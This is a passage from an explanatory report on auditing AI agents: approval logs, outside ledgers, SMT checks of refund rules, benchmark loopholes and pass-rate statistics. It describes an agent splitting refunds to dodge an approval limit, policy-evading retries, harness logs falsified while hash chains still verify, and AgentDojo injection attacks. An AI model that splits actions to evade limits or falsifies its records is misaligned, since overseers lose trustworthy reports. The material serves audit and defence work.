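The pairing ends at the first denial, because a model that receives an error message is in a different situation from one whose request succeeded, and their next requests aren't comparable. To find out what models did after a denial, Hagverdiyev had to let each one choose again. None of these second choices caused harm, but the share that were safe ranged from 54% for Mistral 7B in one condition to 100% for Qwen3 4B. "Safe" includes doing nothing, so even Qwen3 4B's 100% doesn't show that it finished its task.

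### Whether the decision took effect

Even if the log records "deny" for a payment and replay also returns "deny", the payment may still have gone out. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's approval or refusal controls what happens next. They treated stopping refused work and finishing approved work as separate requirements. They checked both against the resulting business records, such as whether an order was cancelled, rather than relying on the agent's messages.

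Three models each handled 100 retail tasks twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. No model carried out a refused action in any of the 300 runs with a refusal. The models left seven of the 300 approved tasks unfinished, in one case because the model cancelled one order and then asked again about a second that the customer had already approved.

The harness, the software that runs the model and calls its tools, caused larger failures. After a pause for approval, the CrewAI framework failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. It still had the approvals on record but no longer scheduled the work, and all 672 went through once the researchers repaired the scheduling. Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations in each of the three tasks where the approvals arrived together. In a test of the Agno framework, a person approved a bank transfer on condition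 that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up the reserve, but the transfer still went ahead in all four trials.

Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating business processes. In four of the 59 workflows they could compare, the protected action went ahead after a person clicked Reject. Three never checked which button the person had pressed. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly and then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four contain an approval step, so an inspection that looked only for such a step would have passed them.

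Deng and colleagues chose many of these cases because they seemed likely to fail, and the CrewAI runs repeat 42 underlying proposals, so the numbers don't estimate how often deployed systems go wrong. The cases do show several points at which what happens can differ from what was decided. To find out whether a refused refund stayed unpaid, an auditor needs the payment processor's records as well as the engine's.

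### What the log has to contain

Suppose the agent had first requested the whole $500 at 10:01, and the engine had refused to pay without approval. The three smaller payments would then look like an attempt to get around the rule. A log that kept only successful payments would omit the 10:01 request, which is the best evidence of what the agent was doing.

Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets approval on the second attempt. If the record omits the failed attempt, an auditor can't tell a clean action from a retry that evades the policy. They argue that a defensible audit needs five things: a usable record of each action, the stages around it (including retries and approvals), the fields that each rule requires, the chain of people and components responsible, and protection against later changes.

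Solozobov built DEMM-Bench to measure how misleading it is to skip these details and check only whether a log exists. It contains 64 invented decisions, recorded in eight styles, including execution traces, signed delegation records and logs from tool firewalls. For each style, one case has complete records and seven have a planted defect, such as a missing policy or conflicting identities. Each check had to classify the records as sufficient or insufficient to answer a question about the decision, such as who authorized it or which policy applied.

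A check that accepted any case with a trace wrongly classified the records as sufficient in 48 of the 64 cases, or 75%. A check for a valid data format had the same error rate, and a check for a signed ledger or similar record was wrong in 32 cases, or 50%. Answering "sufficient" every time would have been wrong in 87.5% of cases. These percentages depend on how many defective cases Solozobov chose to build, so they don't estimate how often real logs are insufficient.

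Solozobov's own method, which examines each property of a decision separately, never wrongly accepted a case. But neither did two simpler checks, one of which only required four kinds of document to be present. Solozobov's method also classified only 56% of the individual properties correctly. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that the weakest checks are inadequate than that any particular replacement is adequate.

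### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

An auditor who has the records can apply a rule to one action and find that it complied, that it violated the rule, or that the records can't settle the matter. A claim about every action in a period needs more. Zhao allows three verdicts on such a claim:

- Contradicted: the records establish that at least one real action within the claim's scope broke the policy. If the violation consists of a missing approval, the approval log must be complete for the relevant period.
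- Supported: there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each one conformed.
- Undecidable: neither condition holds. The auditor then names the missing record.

Zhao's email agent shows how the verdicts work. The claim, set out earlier, is that whenever the agent emailed an attachment outside the firm in March, the email fell under a permission a person had already approved. The auditor considers five pieces of evidence.

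| Evidence | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which let it email any domain and include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable | Settings don't record what the agent sent |
| Email 19: the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway all recorded the same recipient and file, and the server logged a person's approval four seconds before delivery | This email met the policy | Three separately written records agree |
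| Email 23: the agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no permission for it | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted | A confirmation in the chat window is not a permission |
| Email 31: the agent's log names no permission, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email | A permission may have existed in the lost log |
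| The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four | Undecidable for the fourth email | A person may have sent it from the same account |

The verdict on email 23 concerns only the policy, which requires a permission from the server. The user may well have meant to send the email. Zhao argues that an auditor should not count the missing permission for email 31 as a violation, because the permission may have existed even though the surviving records don't show it. The auditor should instead report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping.

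Even without email 23, the March claim wouldn't be supported until someone had matched every delivery in the gateway's log to a permission, because three records agreeing on email 19 show only that email 19 was fine.

### Why a self-written log cannot support a universal claim

The agent never logged the unapproved $250 refund, so its log for March is the same as if the refund had never happened. A method of reading a log is reliable if it returns "supported" only for true claims. Zhao uses cases like this refund to prove that no reliable method can ever return "supported" for a claim about every refund when only the agent and the team that runs it write the log.

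If a method returns "supported" and the claim is false, the method is wrong. If the claim is true, it would be false in a second March that differs only by the added unlogged refund. The log would be the same, so the method would have to return "supported" there too, which would be wrong.

This argument requires only that the auditor can't rule out an omission from the log. It holds however carefully the auditor reads, however many entries the log has, and even if every entry replays correctly and nobody lied. It fails if another record, such as the payment processor's list of every refund it paid, would differ between the two versions of March.

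By the same reasoning, the evidence must meet three conditions. The first is coverage, which means that something must rule out unrecorded violations. This is usually a record that the agent's side doesn't write. The auditor compares this record with the agent's log, looking for payments missing from the log and for log entries without a payment.

The evidence must also show that a person approved the details that matter. If only the agent recorded the approval, the same record could exist even if nobody had given it. An approval that names the order but not the amount doesn't show that anyone agreed to $500. One approval can cover a batch of actions if it specifies what the batch contains, and Zhao doesn't conclude that a person must approve each action separately.

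Finally, the auditor must check the log's completeness separately from its integrity. Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries, and the signatures that show this remain valid even if an action was never logged. Meeting all three conditions may still not be enough, for example if the agent can send money by a route that the independent record doesn't cover.

### Sealed logs and second writers

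Vendors often offer integrity protection as if it settled the matter. A common form is the hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and each log entry R gets a hash h that also depends on the hash before it. In Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' engine,

$$h_i = \text{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, R_i)$$

where SHA256 is a standard hash function and the double bar joins the two pieces of data. If someone edits entry 40 in place, its hash no longer matches, and neither do those after it. But Mohsenzadegan and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the whole log can rewrite every entry and recompute the chain, unless someone keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere or the entries carry a signature the attacker can't forge.

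A hash chain also can't detect entries that were false when they were written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent whose harness writes its own record. They added a hash chain to the record and made the harness falsify it during 28 runs. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, while a ledger kept outside the harness flagged every falsehood.

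The ledger records what passes between the harness and the model, along with the programs the harness starts and the files it changes. A mechanical comparison looks for anything that appears in the ledger or the harness's record but not in both. The 28 runs were an easy test, because Dai and colleagues knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed all the comparison rules before producing any records. The comparison found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

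It also found an omission that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The records of 19 of 28 runs were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason. These records looked complete, and every entry in them was true.

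Reading one record more carefully is a poor substitute for having the second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had tampered with them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%. The same model correctly named the fault the agent had been fixing in 91% of the original runs, so a reader can understand a record well without being able to tell whether it has been altered.

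Outside ledgers have limits too. In one test, the harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before showing it to the model, so the model's side of the ledger contained the same falsehood as the record. The change could be detected only because the ledger had separately recorded the test program's failure code. An operator who controls the ledger could also rewrite it. To check for that, Dai and colleagues compared 708 model calls in the ledger with the model provider's copies and found them identical.

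None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. For refunds, though, the retailer can check the payment processor's own list of payments. That list would show all three parts of the $500, including any that the agent failed to log, but it wouldn't show that a thief had made the request.

### Equal test results with unequal records

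Test results depend on records in the same way. Two developers may both report that an agent passed a safety test, though one kept the tool calls, permissions and exact model version and the other kept little more than the result. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) scores the available evidence on a twelve-item checklist. Each item scores 1 if the evidence is present, 0.5 if it is partial and 0 if it is missing, and the overall score is the average.

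Four traces of completed agent runs scored between 0.458 and 0.833, but they came from different tasks, so differences in record-keeping may not explain the whole spread. A closer comparison used two versions of the same exchange about a billing question, both marked as successes. The plain version scored 0.542. The other version also identified the exact model, the scorer and the monitor, and it scored 0.667. A release check that required the scorer's identity blocked the plain version and passed the other. Solozobov constructed both versions by hand, so they show that runs with the same outcome can be backed by different amounts of evidence, but not how often this happens.

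Solozobov also asked whether anyone could rerun the recorded decisions under different conditions, for example with a permission refused instead of granted. A proper rerun requires the exact model, its full input, its sampling settings, the information given to any monitor, the permissions and policy in force, and enough detail to rebuild the environment. The scoring tool checks for only some of these, and none of the four traces contained everything it checks for.

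Detailed records let a retailer check old test results for a new kind of fraud. Suppose two vendors each report that their agent handled 98% of 1,000 simulated refund requests correctly, but neither considered split refunds. If the first vendor kept every payment with its order number, the retailer can look for split refunds the same day by adding up the payments on each order. The second vendor kept only whether each request was handled correctly, so the retailer has to ask for the whole test again, and by then the vendor may have changed the model.

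## Checking the rules themselves for gaps

Replay takes version 4 of the refund rules as given. Whether those rules are right doesn't depend on what the agent did, so an auditor can start checking them before the agent has handled any requests. The auditor can read them closely or have a program search for requests that the rules wrongly allow or forbid.

### Reading the rules clause by clause

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audits two written policies from τ²-bench. In the benchmark, a language model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop, and it passes a task if the outcome matches an answer key. Cao defines a loophole as a point in a policy where a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text alone.

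The audit applies four tests to every clause. The table shows what they turn up in the retailer's two sentences about refunds.

| Test | Question | Gap in the refund rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the clause cover this situation? | The rules don't mention store credit, or refunds to a card other than the one the customer paid with |
| Boundary | Does it settle the edge cases? | A $195 kettle cost $12 to deliver, and the rules don't specify whether the $200 limit includes delivery |
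| Composition | Do the clauses fit together? | The sentence about refunds above $200 requires approval but doesn't mention an identity check |
| Assumption | Does it depend on something unstated? | The rules require "a person's approval" without specifying whose, and the customer is a person |

A new employee would ask a manager about these points. Cao argues that agents lack an employee's background and access, so different models fill the same gap in different ways.

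Cao sorts loopholes into five kinds:

- Scope gap: the policy is silent on a situation. The airline forbids certain changes to a booking but doesn't mention cancelling it and booking again.
- Silence on an edge case: a clause covers the topic but leaves out a boundary. The airline offers compensation to customers who want to change or cancel a delayed booking, and it is unclear what happens if they want to keep it.
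- Conflicting clauses: two clear rules give opposite instructions for the same situation.
- Implicit precondition: a rule relies on an undefined idea, such as a booking made "within the last 24 hrs" with no starting point.
- Compositional ambiguity: two rules are clear separately, but the policy doesn't settle whether an agent may apply one after the other. Customers can't change basic economy flights, but they can upgrade the cabin, and perhaps then change the flights.

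Just reading the policies was enough to find 17 loopholes, 15 in the airline's policy and two in the shop's. None involved conflicting clauses. Cao excluded the only possible conflict because its answer key was wrong under any interpretation of the policy.

To find out whether the loopholes affected scores, Cao then examined failed tasks from 1,968 runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3. A task counted as affected if the agent had relied on a particular clause, the clause was ambiguous or didn't address the situation, and a competent human could have defended the same decision. Seven of the 50 airline tasks and none of the 114 shop tasks met all three conditions.

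These figures count tasks rather than failures. The published scores imply that the seven tasks produced 53 of about 305 failed airline runs, roughly one in six. The loopholes didn't cause all 53. On one task, for example, all four of Kimi's runs went wrong before reaching the ambiguous clause.

Some of the other failures are hard to blame on the agent. The airline's policy offers a certificate for a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean that the customer had to change the booking first. In one run it changed the flights and then issued a certificate for $150, which was the correct amount, but it failed because the answer key left the flights unchanged.

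The models passed 37% of runs on the affected tasks and 51% on the rest. Part of this difference comes from the method, since Cao confirmed loopholes only on tasks with at least one failed run. This selection doesn't explain why GPT-5, the best of the three models on the other tasks, did 32 percentage points worse on the affected ones, while the other two did only about five points worse. But the size of this gap is uncertain, because seven tasks are very few and two of the three that GPT-5 failed every time depend on the same clause.

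The shop's software made the two loopholes in the shop's rules harmless. Once an agent modified an order, the order's status changed and the tools rejected further changes, however the agent read the unclear clause. Cao suggests that loopholes cause trouble when rules are too complex for the tools to enforce. But the airline's rules were both more complex and less strictly enforced, so comparing the airline with the shop can't show which difference mattered.

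A later version of the benchmark revised all seven tasks but left both policies unchanged. One simulated customer now asks for the cabin upgrade before changing flights, and another refuses any upgrade, so the same ambiguous clause leads to opposite answers. Cao would instead add one sentence telling agents not to propose the upgrade as a workaround unless the customer asks for it. The retailer could similarly either correct refunds one at a time or rewrite the sentence that caused the confusion.

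### Searching every possible request

If the rules are machine-readable, a program can look for some gaps automatically. The usual tool is an SMT solver, which searches for values that make a formula true and can also prove that none exist. (SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories".)

Let a be the amount of a refund in dollars, v mean that the agent has verified the customer's identity, and h mean that a human has approved the refund. A literal translation of the retailer's two sentences is

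$$\text{allow} = (a \le 200 \land v) \lor (a > 200 \land h)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The retailer wants to know whether these rules ever allow a refund above $200 without approval. The solver therefore looks for a request that satisfies

$$\text{allow} \land a > 200 \land \lnot h$$

where ¬ means "not". An amount above $200 makes the first bracket of the rules false, and the lack of approval makes the second one false. No request can satisfy the formula, so the solver answers "unsatisfiable". That answer covers every possible amount, whereas a test with 1,000 requests covers only those 1,000.

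The retailer also wants every refund to follow an identity check, so the solver looks for a request that satisfies allow ∧ ¬v. It finds one: a refund of $201, approved by a human, to somebody whose identity the agent never verified. This is the composition gap in the table above, and the solver can find it without anyone first suspecting that sentence. The retailer can close the gap by requiring the check for every refund:

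$$\text{allow} = v \land (a \le 200 \lor h)$$

Authorization languages already support this kind of search. *Cedar* (2024) presents one such language and a compiler that translates its rules, possible requests and the data those requests refer to into formulas for a solver. The translation is sound, complete and decidable, so the search misses no violation within the model, reports no false ones, and can in principle always reach an answer. Cedar's designers achieved this by limiting what its rules can express.

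*How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains how to compare two sets of rules. The solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other doesn't, and if there is none, the sets are equivalent. For the refund rules before and after the repair, it would find only requests for approved refunds above $200 to unverified customers. Replaying March's log under both versions would show no difference if nobody had made such a request in March.

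### What the proof leaves out

A proof about the refund formula applies to real payments only if the inputs are true and every payment goes through the engine, the same conditions that limit replay. The formula must also match the engine in small details. Cedar, for example, ignores any rule that causes an error. If a rule forbids refunds on flagged accounts but reading the flag causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule, and another rule may allow the refund. If the formula treated the error as a refusal, the proof would be wrong about the engine.

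The software that enforces the rules can also contain mistakes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of permission systems for agents, lists the lack of formally verified enforcement as a gap in the research.

Most rules start as prose, and translating them introduces errors. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that extracts tool-call rules from written policies and checks them mechanically. On the τ²-bench policies, the check repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidate airline rules and 7 of 53 candidate shop rules because of structural defects. The check uses the published tool descriptions and two fixed tables, not the policy text, so it can catch a rule attached to the wrong tool but not one that has $2,000 where the policy has $200.

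A structural repair can also make an agent much less useful. On a set of Slack tasks, the check moved one rule to a different tool. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

*FAVA* (2026) uses a more powerful analysis, in which a solver decides which permissions an agent can have without exposing protected data. It has the same limit, because its guarantee covers the formal model but not whether that model captured everything in the original text.

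### Rules that make legitimate work impossible

Conflicting rules can also forbid something the operator meant to allow. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) found an example in a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, or permissions to take particular actions. Under the policy, an agent must hold certain capabilities before it can get others, and it may not hold certain pairs together.

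Their analyser checked all 28 pairs before deployment. The rules prohibited six, and no permitted pair let the agent both read sensitive data and communicate with the outside world. But the analyser also found that the agent could never obtain the capability to delete a customer's record, because the rules about prerequisites contradicted the rules about forbidden pairs.

The retailer could easily make the same mistake. One rule might require whoever approves a refund above $200 to have spoken to the customer, while an anti-fraud rule bars anyone who has spoken to the customer from approving it. No refund above $200 could then go through. Replay would confirm that each refusal followed the rules, and the solver would confirm that no refund above $200 was issued without approval, because none could be issued at all.

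To catch such conflicts, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have developers list the legitimate workflows, and the analyser checks whether an agent can hold all the capabilities each one needs. After they corrected a similar conflict in a banking policy with 11 capabilities, all six listed workflows were possible. The analyser can't check workflows that the developers didn't list.

### Coverage scores

Operators sometimes summarise how complete their rules are in a single number. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, define one such score:

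$$\text{Coverage}(F,C) = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i=1}^{|F|}\text{mapped}(f_i)$$

F is a list of threats, security requirements and similar items, and C is the set of controls in the software. For each item f in F, mapped(f) is 1 if at least one control in C enforces, monitors or records something about f, and 0 otherwise.

Recording alone is enough for a full score. Suppose the retailer lists ten kinds of refund fraud, blocks three of them, and keeps a log that records all ten. Its coverage is 10/10, and it would still be 10/10 if the retailer removed the three blocks. If an employee then thinks of an eleventh kind that the log doesn't capture, coverage falls to 10/11, or 91%, even though the refund agent is no more dangerous and the retailer knows more about its risks.

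Tripathi and colleagues warn that "Coverage is not proof of security". Their design listed a control for each family of threats and requirements they considered, but in testing the system let 44 of 842 unsafe actions proceed without restriction, including 9 of 43 attempts to escape a sandbox or reach a forbidden network.

They trace these misses mainly to wrong or missing information, such as misclassified documents and incomplete descriptions of tools. Their guarantees apply only when the system has an accurate picture of the situation. The test also couldn't reveal a missing rule, because they define an unsafe action as one that violates at least one part of the policy. An action that did harm in a way the policy didn't address would count as safe.

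### Consistent answers and correct ones

*ToolGuardian* reports an experiment showing that a rule checker can be perfectly consistent and still wrong. Its developers wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single action and eight with several steps. In one multi-step scenario, an agent reads database records with one harmless tool and then updates an outside project page with another, which could leak the records. A checker written as ordinary code judged all 20 scenarios correctly.

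The developers then removed the checker's rules about combinations of actions. The weaker checker still judged all 12 single actions correctly, but it wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. It was still deterministic, so it would make the same four mistakes every time. A test of only single actions would have given both checkers 12 out of 12, a likelihood ratio of 1, so it could not have distinguished them.

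Even the full checker's score of 20 out of 20 is limited evidence, because the developers designed the scenarios alongside the rules. The result mostly shows that the code does what they intended.

### The requirement nobody wrote down

The repaired refund rules satisfy both properties that the retailer gave the solver, yet a thief can still collect $500 in three payments on one order. The solver could find this flaw immediately if the formula included the total already refunded on the order and someone had asked it to check that this total stays under $200 without approval. Nobody requested that check, so the solver would have reported the same two successes whether or not the rules had this flaw.

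Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a similar problem when they tested their system on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the content an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, 5.09% of the attacks succeeded. Some worked because the policy hadn't marked a tool's argument as sensitive or a data source as untrusted. The analyser didn't flag either kind of gap, although the researchers suggest extending it to do so.

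No procedure can guarantee a complete list of requirements. *ToolGuardian* recommends independently written scenarios and mutation tests, among other checks, and operators can also use hazard analysis and reviews by the people affected. Each of these methods finds a somewhat different kind of omission.

Independently written scenarios bring in expectations that don't come from the rules, although they cover only what their writers think of. A fraud investigator who has never read version 4 might write, "A customer asks for $500, is refused, and then asks for $180." The investigator then writes down what should happen, and any disagreement with the rules needs an explanation. This can help a lot. VeriWeave Govern, the engine described in the previous section, did much worse on scenarios that independent readers had labelled than on cases whose answer key shared its own requirements.

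Mutation tests show whether the existing checks are thorough. A tester deliberately adds a small error to the rules and sees whether any check detects it. Suppose the retailer now checks three properties: refunds above $200 need approval, every refund needs an identity check, and verified customers can get refunds of up to $200. The tester makes four changes to the repaired rules.

| Deliberate error | Property that detects it |
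|---|---|
| Raise the limit to $2,000 | Refunds above $200 need approval |
| Remove the identity check | Every refund needs an identity check |
| Lower the limit to $20 | Verified customers can get up to $200 |
| Refuse every refund above $200, even with approval | None |

The undetected error shows that a third property is missing, which is that approved refunds for verified customers should go through. Without it, even rules that refused everyone would have passed. But mutation tests can only alter existing rules. The refund rules contain no running total to remove or change, so these tests would probably never lead anyone to notice split refunds.

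Hazard analysis starts with a loss and works backwards to its possible causes. The retailer might begin with "We pay more than $200 to someone who isn't the customer." That could happen through a stolen password, several small payments, store credit issued by an older tool, or an employee who approves requests without reading them. The analysis can uncover split refunds even though no rule mentions them. It also covers failures that involve employees and other software, which an audit of the rule text would miss. It depends on which losses are listed at the start, so a retailer that lists only its own losses will overlook its customers' losses.

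Customers and support staff can fill in some of that list. A customer who has changed phone numbers may fail the identity check and never get a refund for a broken kettle. The log would show a correct refusal, and all three properties would still hold. The people who bear the losses can also object to how much harm the retailer considers tolerable, a question that analyzing the rules cannot settle.

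The retailer may learn more by asking customers what went wrong with their refunds, and having an engineer turn the answers into properties for the solver, than by having customers write the rules themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people set permission rules for an agent in advance. Their rules blocked less overreach than either of two alternatives, though only the difference from a human-in-the-loop design was statistically reliable. Of the 140 rules, 26 settled a decision in advance and the other 114 required the agent to ask the user at the time. Users had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead when the agent asked.

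## Test suites and pass rates

The refund agent may not follow its rules, even if they are good, and replay can't show whether it does because replay never runs the agent. To find out how the agent handles requests it hasn't seen, the retailer has to test it on new ones. Developers usually do this in a simulated workplace with invented customers, where a wrongful refund costs nothing.

### A simulated shop

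Much of this testing uses τ-bench and its successors. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built an imaginary shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and a written policy, and a similar airline. A single test goes like this:

1. A language model plays the customer. It gets a hidden instruction, such as to return a water bottle, and writes to the agent.
2. The agent reads the policy, talks to the customer, and uses tools that look up or change records in the database.
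3. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one outcome that the task's writers consider correct. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed, such as a price.
4. The agent passes if both checks succeed.

Grading is fast and repeatable because nobody has to judge the conversation, but each task must have exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked the ones the agent rarely passed for ambiguous instructions.

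Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-bench*, gave tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent, because someone with a faulty phone has to change its settings themselves while the agent explains how. A later extension adds a bank and doesn't give the agent the policy. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that leading models' published pass rates on the extension's 97 tasks are around 25% for a single attempt, and that the best models reach only about 40% even with the right documents in the prompt.

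A pass rate reflects several abilities, and following rules may be a small part of it. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from GPT-4o's prompt, its pass rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. Common sense was apparently enough for most of the shop tasks it could do. On the airline tasks, which have more unusual rules, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. A retailer with an unusual refund policy would learn more from the airline result, even though its business is more like the shop.

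### Passing once and passing every time

The customer's messages vary from run to run, so an agent may pass a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent passes the same task on all of k attempts. If the agent passes c of n runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

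where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The older score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Both are averages over all tasks.

Suppose the refund agent passes a task in six of eight runs. Of the 28 possible pairs of runs, both succeed in 15 and at least one succeeds in 27, so pass^2 is 54% and pass@2 is 96%. A programmer who can try several drafts and keep one that works may care about pass@k. Pass^k suits the refund agent better, because the owner of the broken kettle gets one conversation and the retailer needs all such conversations to go well.

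In 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on one attempt, but it passed only about a quarter of them on all eight attempts. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would have passed all eight attempts on only about 2% of the tasks. So it must have passed some tasks almost always and others rarely. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Suppose two agents both pass 90% of runs. The first always fails the same ten tasks in 100, and the second has a 10% chance of failing any task. Their pass^8 scores are 90% and 43%. The retailer can send the first agent's ten problem cases to staff, but it can't do the same for the second agent, which could fail on any task.

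Newer models are much more accurate than older ones, but their dependability has not improved as much. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task. They scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that passed. The score is 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if four of five pass, and close to 0 if about half do. Consistency remained low even for recent models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the pass rate.

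Results can differ between runs of the same task even when the tester sets the model to always choose its most likely output. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to small numerical differences in how servers process requests. One run per task can't reveal this variation, and some experimenters who repeat runs don't report it. *AgentMercury* (2026), for example, ran each τ-bench task four times but gives only the average success rate for a single attempt.

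### What a clean run shows

Suppose the retailer runs 300 independent simulated requests and the agent handles all of them correctly. If the agent's true failure rate were p, the chance of a clean run would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 5%, this is about one in five million, so the retailer can effectively rule that rate out. At 0.1%, it is 74%, so a clean run would be unsurprising.

The usual convention is to rule out every rate at which a clean run would have less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

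$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 trials, the bound is 0.99%, so a perfect score is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 100 failures in the retailer's 10,000 monthly requests.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such tests would show no failures. It doesn't mean the rate has a 95% probability of being below 1%. That probability would also depend on what the retailer believed beforehand. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

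The retailer said earlier that it could accept one wrongful payment in 1,000 requests. To get the bound that low, it needs about 3,000 trials with no wrongful payments.

### How far a clean run should move an opinion

A bound doesn't tell the retailer how much the test should change its mind. For that it needs a likelihood ratio, and Kaur derives one for a clean run. The calculation compares an unacceptable failure rate p with an acceptable rate, here half as large:

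$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}$$

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts, contains 520 prompts. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a clean run of 520 trials has a ratio of 0.07, which moves someone from even odds to a 7% probability that the policy is inadequate. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77 and the probability falls only to about 44%. At 0.01%, it falls only to 49%.

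Turning the formula round gives the number of clean, independent trials that each kind of claim needs.

| What the clean run should achieve | Unacceptable rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the policy is inadequate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave an agent with this rate less than a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
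| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Each column requires ten times as many trials as the one to its left. Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an illustrative limit on what is feasible, and testing with a fixed set of prompts cannot establish any claim in the last column within that limit. A deliberate search for failures can need far fewer trials if it finds them much more often in bad policies than in good ones.

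The formula also shows when a clean run is stronger evidence than a run with exactly one failure. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, the two runs are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is about 0.69 divided by the number of trials, which is 0.13% for 520 trials and 0.23% for the retailer's 300. The clean run is stronger evidence when the unacceptable rate is higher than that, as in the earlier comparison of 1% with 0.5%. At lower rates the single failure is stronger, but its ratio is never above 2 because the bad agent fails only twice as often as the good one.

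Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Kaur claims no new mathematics, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the zero-failure bound in 1983. Anyone can check the table's arithmetic, so the affiliation matters little there. But the failure rates are assumptions, as is the choice to treat half the unacceptable rate as acceptable. A retailer that wanted to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.9% would need far more trials.

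### Why 300 tests may not be 300 trials

All these numbers depend on the trials being independent. Suppose the retailer's tester wrote 30 refund stories and had a language model reword each one ten times. If the agent handles one version of a story correctly, it probably handles the other nine correctly too, so the 300 tests contain less information than 300 unrelated ones.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each group contains m tests and the results within a group have correlation ρ, the effective number of trials is

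$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With m = 10 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the retailer's 300 tests are equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If the rewordings made no difference, the correlation would be 1, and the retailer would have 30 independent trials and a bound of 9.5%. Kaur warns that putting the effective number into the earlier formulas gives only a rough guide, and recommends a statistical model of the groups instead.

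This correction can be impossible if a report doesn't define what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, for a total of 1,640, and reported that four prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. That gives a failure rate per prompt. The rate per response is more relevant to users, but readers can't calculate it because the card doesn't give the number of bad responses.

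Repeated runs of one task raise the same problem. Running 50 airline tasks eight times each gives a good estimate of the agent's consistency on those tasks, but the 400 runs are not independent trials of how it handles airline customers.

This is why a bound of one in 1,000 is harder to get than it sounds. In 2024, Yao and colleagues paid about 61 cents per conversation for the agent and the simulated customer together, so 3,000 conversations would have cost about $1,830. Writing 3,000 different refund stories, each with a correct answer, would cost more. The original shop and airline tests had 165 tasks in total.

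### From the test to real customers

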